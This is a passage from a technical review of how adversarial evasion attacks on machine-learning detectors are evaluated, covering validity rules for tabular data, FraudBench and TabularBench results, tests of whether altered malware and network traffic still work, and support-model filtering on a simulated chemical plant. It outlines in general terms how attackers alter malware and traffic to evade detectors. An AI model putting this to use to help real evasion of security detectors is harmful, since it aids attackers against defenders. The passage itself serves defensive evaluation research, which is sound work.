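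This approach probably suits malware better than industrial sensors. An attacker who controls a sensor or valve can usually move its value up or down, so there is no safe direction to build into the detector.

### Bracketing the true distance

The true distance lies between a lower bound and the distance an attack needs. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, Weng and colleagues' average CLEVER score was 0.82 and the strongest L2 attack needed 1.11 on average, so the true average is probably between the two. For a network that classifies small photographs, the figures were 0.072 and 0.195. This proportionally wider gap could mean the attack was weak, the bound was loose, or both.

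For very small networks, formal verification can find the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used it to check a strong attack and found that the attack's perturbations were often within 6.6% to 13% of the minimum. But verification can take hours for a single input, even with only a few hundred neurons.

The bracket also shows whether there is enough evidence to rank two detectors. Suppose attacks need an average perturbation of 1.4 on detector A and 2.5 on detector B. B looks more robust, but a better attack on B might need an average of only 1. A proven lower bound of 1.6 on B's average would settle the ranking because it exceeds A's 1.4, but a bound of 0.8 would not. CLEVER only estimates the lower bound, so a ranking that relies on it could be wrong if the estimate is too high.

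Any lower bound on the evasion distance also applies to the harmful evasion distance, which can't be smaller. But an attack gives an upper bound on the harmful evasion distance only if the sample it produces is valid and still harmful.

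## Checking that an altered sample could exist

An attack with no limits on what it changes can produce a network record with half a packet in it, or a loan whose monthly payment doesn't match its interest rate. The detector may classify such a record as normal, but no attacker could send it, and many systems would reject it before it reached the detector. Evaluators therefore need rules for which samples are possible. They can apply the rules after the attack, by discarding samples that break them, or during the attack, by keeping every altered sample within them. On one set of loan data, applying the rules during the attack instead of afterward raised the average number of valid successes from fewer than 4 to more than 2,800.

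### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, add a validity condition to the usual size limit. The attack may use a perturbation δ only if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys every rule in Ω

where ε is the perturbation budget and Ω is the list of rules for the domain. They distinguish four kinds of rule. The valve examples in this table are invented, and the others come from datasets that researchers have used.

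| Kind of rule | Network traffic | Loan application | Water valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes | The amount is positive | The position is between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) |
| Type | The protocol is exactly one of TCP, UDP and ICMP | The loan has exactly one term | An on-off valve is at 0 or 1, never at 0.4 |
| Relation between features | The SSH service runs over TCP | The amount, rate and term determine the monthly instalment | No water flows through a closed valve |
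| Out of the attacker's reach | Round-trip time | Credit-bureau records | A pressure gauge on a separate network |

Type rules are easy to break by accident. Detectors often use one-hot encoding, which stores a category as one feature per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for the rest. A gradient attack that moves every feature by 0.05 can produce a connection that is 95% TCP and 5% UDP, which cannot exist on a real network.

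Relations are harder to satisfy because the attack has to change several features together. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, check loans against the standard repayment formula:

instalment = amount · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs $332.14 a month. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000, the instalment has to fall to $298.93, and any other figure gives the record away.

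The rules about which features an attacker can change depend on the attacker as well as the domain. A borrower can overstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's files, but a corrupt bureau employee might. Some recent papers leave these rules out. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets its attack alter every feature of a network record and lists this as a limitation. None of the five attacks in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) enforces any validity rule, although the paper notes that packet counts restrict the number of bytes per packet.

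Engineers can write the rules from protocol standards or physical limits, or software can learn them from data. Sheatsley and colleagues allow a protocol and another feature to occur together only if at least one training record contains both. *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules from examples and uses a logic solver to repair samples that break them. Learned rules save work but can be too strict, because an attacker may send a legal combination that nobody has recorded. This is a particular problem for detectors trained only on normal data, since rules learned from the same data could exclude real attacks simply because they are unusual.

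A valid sample may also be harmless. The reopened valve from the first section breaks no rules, and neither does ordinary traffic. In the loan data, a borrower who gets past the detector by inventing a higher income is as risky as before, but one who asks for less money may now be a safer customer. A validity check doesn't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator still needs to check for harm.

### How often standard attacks break the rules

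*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri et al., 2025) tested seven well-known attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a public dataset of benign and malicious network connections. The attacks altered the malicious connections. The attack with the highest share of invalid samples produced 80.3%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, produced the fewest. The researchers considered PGD, FGSM and BIM poorly suited to network data because these attacks tend to change every feature.

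They then discarded the invalid samples and measured each attack's "severity" again. They don't define the term, but it appears to be the percentage of samples that the model misclassifies. For most attacks it fell by between 52.49% and 99.84%. They also tried the samples on other models, with these results before and after filtering:

| Model | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA (changes few features) |
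|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 → 1.70 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 36.32 → 25.55 |
| Random forest | 48.03 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 41.61 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 35.39 → 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 54.38 → 0.16 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 23.83 → 9.98 |

Severity rises from 35.39 to 44.13 after filtering. Discarding samples can't create new successes, so severity is presumably a share of the samples that survive the filter. Some of these shares may be based on few samples. The filter also keeps only TCP records, so it would discard valid UDP or ICMP records. The share of invalid samples may therefore be too high.

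NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of KDD Cup 99, a 1999 dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues note that even a similar network would behave differently today because its hardware and software have changed. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the attacks work than of the risk to a current network.

Grini and colleagues conclude that the rules make models more robust because they leave attackers fewer options. But Sheatsley and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same dataset in 2020. They enforced the rules while the attack was running, and over 95% of their attempts succeeded.

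Their attack changes the feature that would help most, then adjusts any other features that are no longer consistent with it. For example, TFTP runs over UDP and FTP runs over TCP, so if the attack switches a connection's service from TFTP to FTP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that a TCP connection can't have to zero. The result is valid traffic, although a network attack that relied on TFTP may no longer work. In one run, the algorithm changed about four features per sample on average.

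Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether an attack still works is hard. They instead froze random sets of features, reasoning that some of these would be the ones the attack needs. When only five of the 41 features could be changed, slightly under half of the attempts still succeeded. That rate is surprisingly high, but it doesn't establish that any particular sample would still do harm.

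### Why the timing of the check matters

An invented example shows how the two groups could disagree. A malicious connection sends 10 packets totaling 5,000 bytes, so the mean packet size is 500 bytes. The detector uses only this mean and raises an alarm when it is below 600 bytes.

| Attack | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Alarm? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
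| Unrestricted | 10 | 5,000 | 600 | No | No |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | No | Yes |

The unrestricted attack raises the mean packet size but leaves the total byte count unchanged, because the total has no effect on the detector's score. Ten packets with a mean of 600 bytes must total 6,000 bytes, and the unchanged total doesn't match, so the filter discards the sample and the evaluator records no successes. The constraint-aware attack on the same detector also recalculates the total, which in practice means padding the packets, so its sample passes the filter.

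Simonetto and colleagues built this kind of repair into a gradient attack called CAPGD. For each broken rule, CAPGD subtracts a penalty from the quantity it maximizes, and the penalty grows as the sample gets further from satisfying the rule. After each step, the attack recalculates any feature that the others determine, such as the instalment. It also halves its step size when progress stalls, and runs once from the original sample and once from a random point nearby.

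An attack that takes account of the rules for valid samples can still fail if its search is weak. On data from the American lender Lending Club, one neural network correctly classified 68.3% of the bad loans before any attack. LowProFool, an attack that ignores relations between features, left this at 68.3% because the researchers counted invalid samples as failures. The researchers' older attack, CPGD, also left it at 68.3%, even though it takes the rules into account. Its newer version, CAPGD, reduced it to 0.2%.

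### FraudBench's four protocols

FraudBench compares filtering with enforcement directly by attacking the same models with the same budget under different protocols. It uses four public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Fraud or default | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One option per category, no negative amounts |
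| LCLD | Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, no more open accounts than total accounts |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One option per category, ranges |

Zeng and colleagues took a tenth of each dataset and used a fifth of that for testing. They trained three kinds of model: a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two and a logistic regression. The main attacks were CAPGD, which needs gradients, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. The attacks could change each feature by at most 0.1 on its processed scale, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features.

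The protocols differ only in how they handle the rules:

| Protocol | Rules enforced during the attack? | Invalid samples discarded afterwards? | Features the attack may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (A) | No | No | All |
| Post-hoc filtering (B) | No | Yes | All |
| Rules enforced (C1) | Some, by repair after each step | No, but invalid samples don't count as valid successes | All |
| Rules plus mask (C2) | Some, by repair after each step | No, but invalid samples don't count as valid successes | Only those an attacker could influence |

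For loans, the repair overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula. For IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest value in each category group to 1 and the others to 0. The mask lets a borrower change details such as the loan amount, income and purpose, but not credit-bureau records or the lender's internal scores.

Zeng and colleagues count a success whenever the model's prediction changes and the altered sample is valid. A change in either direction counts, so the totals include false alarms on legitimate records as well as evasion. These are the results for CAPGD against the undefended neural network, averaged over three training runs:

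| Dataset | Valid successes, filtering | Valid successes, rules enforced | Valid successes, rules plus mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD isn't in the table because it has no rules to enforce. It served as a control, and filtering made no difference there.

On the loan data, an evaluator who relied on filtering out invalid samples would have found almost no successful attacks, although thousands of valid ones existed within nearly the same budget. An unrestricted attack almost never satisfies the repayment formula by chance, because it would have to produce exactly the right instalment. The budgets differ slightly because the repair comes after the budget check, so a recalculated instalment can exceed the limit by a small amount.

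The mask increased the count, even though it gives the attacker fewer options, because frozen features can't break any rules. Without the mask, 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid samples, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in all. With the mask, the total was about the same, but every sample was valid. The features that a borrower controls were therefore enough to change nearly all of these predictions.

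On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. The same calculation gives about 198 changed predictions without the mask and only 4 with it, so the attack seems to have depended on features that a fraudster can't change. This is reassuring for the operator if the mask is right. Zeng and colleagues call it conservative, and a fraudster who could change one more useful feature might do much better.

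Even the constraint-aware counts may be too low. With a budget of 0.1, the original category keeps a value of at least 0.9 and no other can exceed 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. The counts therefore leave out attacks in which a fraudster pays with a different type of card.

### What the precision-recall scores add

FraudBench also reports PR-AUC, the measure that puts more weight on whether alarms are correct:

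| Dataset | No attack | Unrestricted | Filtering | Rules enforced | Rules plus mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

The Sparkov model appears useless under the unrestricted attack, but most of that damage disappears when the attack must keep categorical values valid. On the loan data, the unrestricted score is accurate even though nearly all the samples behind it are invalid. The amount by which ignoring the rules exaggerates the danger therefore varies, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction.

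On the three datasets with rules to check, the filtered scores are almost identical to the scores with no attack. Zeng and colleagues say they compute the filtered scores on the valid altered samples, but on IEEE-CIS almost no valid samples remained, so there would have been almost nothing to score. Their software probably replaces each invalid altered record with the original. If so, the filtered scores mostly measure ordinary detection performance on unaltered records.

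This probably also explains why the rankings change. Square Attack gave these PR-AUC scores for the three models, from best to worst:

| Dataset | Unrestricted | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD | XGBoost 0.774, ensemble 0.728, neural network 0.651 | The same |
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, ensemble 0.516, neural network 0.432 |
| LCLD | XGBoost 0.179, ensemble 0.139, neural network 0.121 | Ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, neural network 0.305 |
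| Sparkov | XGBoost 0.109, ensemble 0.074, neural network 0.003 | XGBoost 0.678, neural network 0.625, ensemble 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering completely reverses the ranking from the unrestricted attack, so XGBoost replaces the neural network in first place. Neither ranking is a safe guide for choosing a fraud detector, because the unrestricted one includes impossible payments and the filtered one may mostly reflect performance without an attack. The ensemble scored 0.516 on IEEE-CIS under filtering, but this did not show that it was robust, since it scored only 0.030 in a separate test with the rules and mask in place. XGBoost has no comparable result because CAPGD can't attack it.

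The same test compared defences for the neural network. Training on altered samples raised PR-AUC from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS, from 0.105 to 0.316 on LCLD and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping extreme input values lowered the score on two of these datasets and didn't improve it on the third.

Zeng and colleagues caution that three training runs may be too few for data as unbalanced as CCFD, whose test set contains only about ten frauds. They also note that their budget is a standardised stress test and doesn't reflect what each change would cost a fraudster or how much money the fraudster would gain. They leave more datasets, more repair methods and wider comparisons with other constraint-aware attacks to future work.

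### The same contrast in TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) covers more models, testing over 200 neural networks on data about botnets, loans, malware, phishing and intensive-care patients. Its attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then tries a slower genetic search, which mutates and recombines candidate samples, on the samples where CAPGD failed. CAA is applied only to samples from the critical class that the model already classifies correctly, and invalid altered samples count as failed attacks. For the security datasets, the reported "robust accuracy" is therefore a detection rate under attack, which measures evasion better than FraudBench's count of changes in both directions.

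TabularBench also supplies the comparison that FraudBench lacks, several models under both an unrestricted and a constraint-aware attack. These are the shares of phishing addresses that five ordinary networks detected:

| Network | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Constraint-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
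| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

The two networks that look safest under the unrestricted attack perform worst under the constraint-aware one. Their apparent robustness probably came from the unrestricted attack producing invalid addresses.

FraudBench is narrower than TabularBench but includes tree-based models, which banks commonly use. Its separate protocols show how much of a change comes from the rules and how much from the mask. TabularBench measures perturbations only with the L2 norm, covers only two-class problems, and tests only defences based on extra training data and training on altered samples.

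A constraint-aware attack can also fail because it isn't run for long enough. In the earlier tests by Simonetto and colleagues on the botnet data, which has 360 rules, CAPGD had no success against any of the five networks. The genetic search cut TabNet's detection rate from 96.1% to zero but left RLN's at 94.0%. RLN's rate also fell to zero when the researchers increased the search from 100 rounds to 1,000.

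### What filtering is good for

Filtering checks whether the one altered sample that the attack returned is valid. If it isn't, the evaluator still doesn't know whether another perturbation within the budget, perhaps one very close to the rejected one, would produce a valid sample that evades the detector. A low count of valid evading samples after filtering therefore measures how efficiently the attack produces valid samples, and the detector may or may not be robust.

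Each sample that passes the filter is a valid input that evades the detector, so the number of these samples is a lower bound on how many original samples an attacker could get through. If nearly every sample fails, the attack is unsuitable, and the evaluator can tell what to repair from the rules it breaks most often.

Constraint-aware attacks need the same check at the end, since a repair may cover only some of the rules. On IEEE-CIS, only 45% of the altered samples were valid after FraudBench repaired the categories. Sometimes filtering is the only option. For example, a hydraulic simulator might reject an impossible combination of valve positions and flows without indicating how to fix it. The evaluator can then run the attack many times from different starting points and keep the samples that pass, as long as they report how many attempts this took.

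*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* proposes AURORA, a tool that gives doubtful samples less weight instead of discarding them. A sample counts in full up to a threshold distance from the original, a tenth as much at twice that distance, and less beyond that. Breaking category rules adds to the distance only if the sample has already passed the threshold. A record within the threshold that is 95% TCP and 5% UDP would therefore count as a complete success, although no attacker could send it. Gradual weights make sense for implausible samples, but an impossible one should count as a failure however close it is to the original.

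## Testing whether an altered attack still works

A validity check can confirm that an altered record could exist, but not that the attack it describes would still do any damage. To test that, the evaluator has to produce the program, packets or control commands that the record describes and observe what they do. Many published attacks are never tested this way, because they alter only the numbers that the detector receives.

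### The object behind the features

Before a detector examines a program or a connection, software usually reduces it to features, such as the permissions that an app requests or the mean packet size. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this step as x = φ(z), where z is the real object and x is its feature vector. A feature-space attack alters x, while a problem-space attack alters z and then extracts the features again.

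Changing a photograph's feature vector x is nearly the same as changing the photograph z itself, because an attacker can set each pixel separately. For programs and network traffic, there is usually no way to work backwards from x to z, because several programs can share a feature vector and some vectors match no working program.

Even when a suitable object exists, building it tends to change more features than the attacker wanted. An app that makes one extra function call also needs the parameters and supporting code for that call, and the detector may notice these too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted changes side-effect features, η:

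φ(altered object) = x + δ + η

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an app's score is above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. A change that lowers the score by 1.2 would bring it to -0.2 and avoid the alarm. But if the code needed to support that change adds 0.5, the real app scores 0.3 and the detector still raises an alarm.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its feature vector exists under the same domain's rules. The reverse also holds if the attacker can make every feature change the rules allow, but few attackers can do that with data other than images. Without that ability, an attack that works on the feature vector may have no real counterpart. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) therefore describes feature-space success rates as systematic overestimates of what attackers can achieve.

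Bunzel and Siwakoti altered attack traffic by adjusting the time gaps between packets, which clearly shifted their network detector's anomaly score while the traffic was in memory. But a saved traffic recording stores times in whole microseconds, and those times have to run forwards. When the researchers saved the altered traffic and read it back, the scores returned almost to those of the original attack. One of their two proposed defences caught 99.7% of the altered samples, but they tested it on the versions in memory, so this is weak evidence that it would catch traffic an attacker could send.

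### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that an attack on a real object must meet. They applied these conditions to their own attack, which tries to evade Android malware detectors by copying pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones.

| Condition | What it requires | How the Android attack tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | It only adds code |
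| Preserved semantics | The object still does what it did before | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Routine cleaning or filtering doesn't undo the change | Analysis tools can't easily tell that the added code is unused |

The preserved semantics condition concerns whether an altered attack still does harm. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they give the same results on a set of tests. The choice of tests therefore matters greatly, because an app that no longer steals anything will pass if the only test is whether it starts.

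Evaluators have five main ways to check directly whether an altered attack still does harm. From roughly strongest to weakest, they can run the altered program, replay the altered traffic, simulate the physical process, allow only changes that should not break the attack, or ask experts.

### Running the altered program

A sandbox is an isolated computer on which analysts can run malware and record what it does. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, ran Windows malware in a sandbox five times before altering it and five times after, and recorded the calls it made to operating system functions. They needed several runs because the same malware can behave differently each time, depending on timing, the network and deliberate periods of inactivity. They counted the behaviour as preserved if every call that appeared in all five runs of the original also appeared in at least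 one run of the altered version. By this test, 89% of the altered malware kept its behaviour.

Digregorio and colleagues call 89% a lower bound because chance differences between runs could explain some of the failures. But the test can also pass malware that no longer works. Suppose the original always finds private files and then sends them out. If one altered run only finds files and another only sends data, the two runs together contain every required call, although neither stole anything.

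An older study, *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), compared call sequences before and after alteration and judged all 18,000 samples functional. That success rate is surprisingly high, given how much behaviour varied between runs in the later work. The study's more convincing evidence comes from a single sample, an altered copy of the WannaCry ransomware, which still encrypted files when the researchers ran it. This tests for the harm itself, which matters because a program can still run but no longer be malicious, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) points out.

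The result depends heavily on how thorough the test is. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested several Android attacks, including its own, at three levels: whether the altered apps installed, whether they ran without serious errors, and whether they still made the originals' security-relevant function calls.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without serious errors | Made the original's calls |
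|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

(For the attack with two repairs, the paper's text gives 38 instead of 32.) An evaluator who checked only whether the apps installed would have given ADE a perfect score, although five in six of its apps had lost some of their behaviour.

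Scano and colleagues then multiplied each attack's evasion rate by its share of working apps. Against a detector called Drebin, AdvDroidZero's success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Even 48% may be too high. A larger share of AdvDroidZero's apps ran than installed, so the 50 apps in the later tests probably came from those that had already installed. In that case, only about 37% of its apps would work, and its success rate would be nearer 31%. The estimate is also rough, because a result of 28 out of 50 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42% to 69%.

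An altered attack can also fail the check for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that also broke when the researchers repackaged them unchanged, and in the other two the recording tool missed some of the calls. An evaluator should therefore put unaltered originals through the same procedure. In the dataset behind *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020), more than 90% of the original malware didn't work, and the researchers excluded it.

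A sandbox can also miss harmful behavior, because some malware stays inactive when it detects an artificial environment. This is one reason Scano and colleagues used a physical phone.

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls running every sample in a sandbox inefficient and unrealistic. Digregorio and colleagues allowed up to five minutes per run, so ten runs take up to 50 minutes per sample. On their 35 virtual machines, 1,000 samples would take up to about a day. That seems practical for a final check, but sandboxing every version would be too slow for an attack that tries thousands of versions of each sample.

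### Replaying altered traffic

For a network attack, the evaluator can send the altered packets across a test network. *NetGuise* (2026) did this with traffic disguised to get past a censor's classifier. Every altered flow replayed without a failed or shortened packet, and 80.1% of the flows still evaded the classifier after crossing the network. Only 3.2% evaded it with the disguise switched off, so the network wasn't responsible for the evasion.

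This rules out the problem that Bunzel and Siwakoti found, because the classifier was tested on packets that had actually been sent over a network. But it doesn't show that the attack still causes harm. Replay software normally sends recorded packets without adapting to the replies, so an intrusion that depends on responding to the server may fail even though every packet arrives. To test for harm, the evaluator needs a live target and a sign of damage chosen in advance, such as a server that stops responding or a file that leaves the network. Most of the effort goes into setting up a vulnerable target for each type of attack.

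### Simulating the physical process

Testing altered attacks on a working chemical plant is unsafe. Unlike a recording of commands, a process simulator can estimate the physical damage an attack would cause, because it computes how flows, temperatures and pressures respond to the controls.

Running an altered attack in a simulator also reveals its side effects. An attack that alters both control settings and measurements, like the one by Perales Gómez and colleagues, may combine settings with a temperature that those settings would never produce. With a simulator, the evaluator can enter only the altered settings, let the simulator compute the measurements, and pass the result to the detector, which may well raise the alarm again. If the intruder can also forge readings, the detector should receive the forged values while the simulator computes the real ones. Perales Gómez and colleagues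 instead used additional classifiers to judge their altered samples, which takes much less work.

The evaluator has to decide how long the altered settings last and what counts as harm, such as water pressure below a stated minimum for ten minutes. A valve that closes for five seconds may cause no trouble. The simulator can also be wrong, particularly in the unusual conditions that attacks create. It may leave out safety equipment or an operator who steps in. Building an accurate model of a particular plant is expensive, but the evaluator can then use it to test many samples.

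### Allowing only changes that preserve behaviour

An evaluator can avoid testing each altered sample by restricting the attack to changes that shouldn't affect what the sample does. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses changes such as replacing a program's instructions with equivalent ones. Every altered sample keeps its behaviour if the reasoning behind the changes is correct and the software applies them correctly.

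Even when the idea behind an attack is sound, the attack often fails because of the software that carries it out. Pierazzi and colleagues guarded their added code with conditions that are always false, so that it would never run. As a basic check, they installed and started the altered apps on an emulator. But when Scano and colleagues tried the published attack on Drebin, it built only 4 of 100 altered apps, and none of the 4 would run. After a first repair, it built all 100, but none of the 50 they tested would run, because Android rejected some of the supporting code that the attack had copied in.

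*MAB-Malware* (2020) reports a similar problem on Windows. The researchers applied edits from an existing toolkit to 50 malware samples and compared their behaviour in a sandbox. Most types of edit broke 63.24% of the files. When they rewrote the edits more carefully, fewer than 8% broke.

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) proposes a less demanding safeguard: testing each type of change in a sandbox before the attack begins. It uses harmless programs for this because they aren't designed to behave differently under observation. This can catch a faulty change early, but it may miss changes that are safe separately and cause a crash together, so it seems sensible to run a random selection of the finished samples as well.

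Restricting the changes can also make a detector look more robust than it is, because a real attacker may accept losing part of the malware's behaviour, or may know a safe change that the evaluator left out.

### Asking experts

Research on malware often assumes an oracle that can tell whether two files do the same thing. In practice, malware analysts or automated tools such as sandboxes take its place, as Li, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*. An expert can use knowledge that no test contains, for example that a half-closed valve matters only when demand is high.

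Expert review is slow, experts may disagree, and few people can tell from a table of numbers whether an altered connection would still work. Studies that survey people also tend to measure something other than whether the attack works. Pierazzi and colleagues compare several attacks, including one on software that identifies a program's author. In that study, developers judged whether the altered code looked as if a person had written it. Their answers show whether the code is plausible, but it might still fail to run.

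If experts are the only option, several of them should judge each sample without knowing which ones have been altered, and the samples should include some unaltered attacks. The evaluator should also set the required level of agreement beforehand, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they required 70% of people to agree on a digit.

### The gap in network intrusion studies

Studies of network intrusion detectors have often skipped all of these checks. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) found that few papers assumed attackers with realistic knowledge and access. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reviewed work published since 2022 and concluded that existing attacks focus on evading the model and lack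 a thorough evaluation of whether the altered traffic is still malicious.

They single out three attacks, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, as the most practical, and say that all three keep their malicious function. But their summary cites no measured damage for any of them. For the 2025 attack, they infer this from its design, because it leaves the content of the attack packets unchanged. All three attacks also have other drawbacks. The 2023 attack, for example, assumes that the intruder has half of the detector's training data.

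One recent exception is *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025), which measured something close to harm. It compared the bandwidth of two flooding attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic, before and after alteration. The KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.009 for one flood and 0.013 for the other, so the altered floods were about as heavy as the originals. This is good evidence that the floods still work, even without a measurement of their effect on the target. Bandwidth would reveal little, however, about whether an altered attack can still steal a password.

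Other recent papers limit their claims instead. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, whose attack ignores protocol rules, presents its evasion results as a weakness of the model, not as proof that anyone could generate the traffic, which is fair for a feature-space test. The missing checks don't show that the attacks are harmless either, so the title of elShehaby and Matrawy's paper goes further than the evidence on harm. Nobody knows what share of the altered traffic in most of these studies would still have worked.

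### What replaces perturbation size

Hardly anyone looks at a malware file, so whether the altered program still works matters more than how much the attacker changed. *PLAA* (2026) similarly argues that, for malicious traffic, complying with the protocol matters more than resembling the original. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) note in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that even for images, researchers disagree about whether the norms usually used to measure changes are meaningful.

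Scano and colleagues' results show how perturbation size can mislead. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector needed to change 1.0 features on average to evade Drebin and 6.2 to evade a version hardened against such attacks. By average perturbation size, the hardened version is about six times as robust. But changing the extra five features hardly hindered the attacker, since the attack evaded both detectors every time and the altered apps were on average only 0.17% larger than the originals.

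For malware, the evaluator should instead set limits like those a real attacker faces, including which kinds of change are possible, how many the attack may make, and how often it may query the detector. Scano and colleagues allowed their attack 300 changes and 40 queries when it had no inside knowledge. The main result is then the share of samples that evade the detector within those limits and still work.

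The amount of change can still matter, because heavy alteration may leave traces. Salman and colleagues trained a model to tell altered programs from originals and found that substantial changes can reveal the technique used to make them. They measure change by edit distance, the number of bytes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one file into the other, adjusted for file length. Edit distance is more informative than a norm on the features because it describes the file that the attacker has to deliver. A limit on how far each reading moves still makes sense in a control room, where an operator may be watching.

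## Using additional models to judge whether a sample is still anomalous

Running an altered attack in a simulator or showing it to an expert takes minutes or longer, and an evaluation can produce millions of altered samples. In 2022, Perales Gómez and colleagues proposed using other classifiers to judge the samples. They train a few models, called support models, on the same data as the detector, and discard a sample that evades the detector if most of the support models also classify it as normal. This is fast enough for millions of samples. But support models also make mistakes, and they are trained to recognise anomalies, which isn't quite the same as recognising harmful samples.

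### How the method works

The method has four steps: train the detector and the support models, attack the detector, remove the samples that seem neutralised, and compute empirical robustness (ER) on the rest. The support models classify samples only as normal or abnormal, even if the detector distinguishes many types of anomaly.

Perales Gómez and colleagues want support models that learn nearly the same boundary each time they are trained, because otherwise the robustness figure would vary between runs. This favours random forests and XGBoost over neural networks with many settings. The models also have to generalise well enough that the region they all classify as normal contains the true normal class, even if this makes them less accurate than the detector. They should be built very differently from the detector, so that a perturbation designed to fool it is less likely to fool them too.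 Their speed matters little because they never have to monitor a plant in real time.

With two support models, a majority means both, so a sample is removed only if both classify it as normal. With three models, two votes are enough to remove it. Adding a third model to a pair can therefore increase the number of samples removed but never reduce it, regardless of the new model's accuracy.

### The test on a simulated chemical plant

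The researchers tried the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The simulation records the plant's features every three minutes, and each sample of 260 values covers five consecutive records. The dataset has 20 types of anomaly, but the researchers dropped three that barely differ from normal operation.

The researchers compared a small LSTM with a convolutional network (1D-CNN) that has about five times as many parameters, and used a random forest and XGBoost as support models. The attack altered each sample in up to 100 steps of 0.005 standard deviations, stopping as soon as the sample evaded the detector.

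| | 1D-CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Evaded the detector | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
| Removed as neutralised | 462,023 (15%) | 270,110 (10%) |
| Kept as truly adversarial | 2,545,456 | 2,382,082 |
| Median ER after filtering | 1.110 | 0.601 |
| F1 score without an attack | 0.976 | 0.929 |

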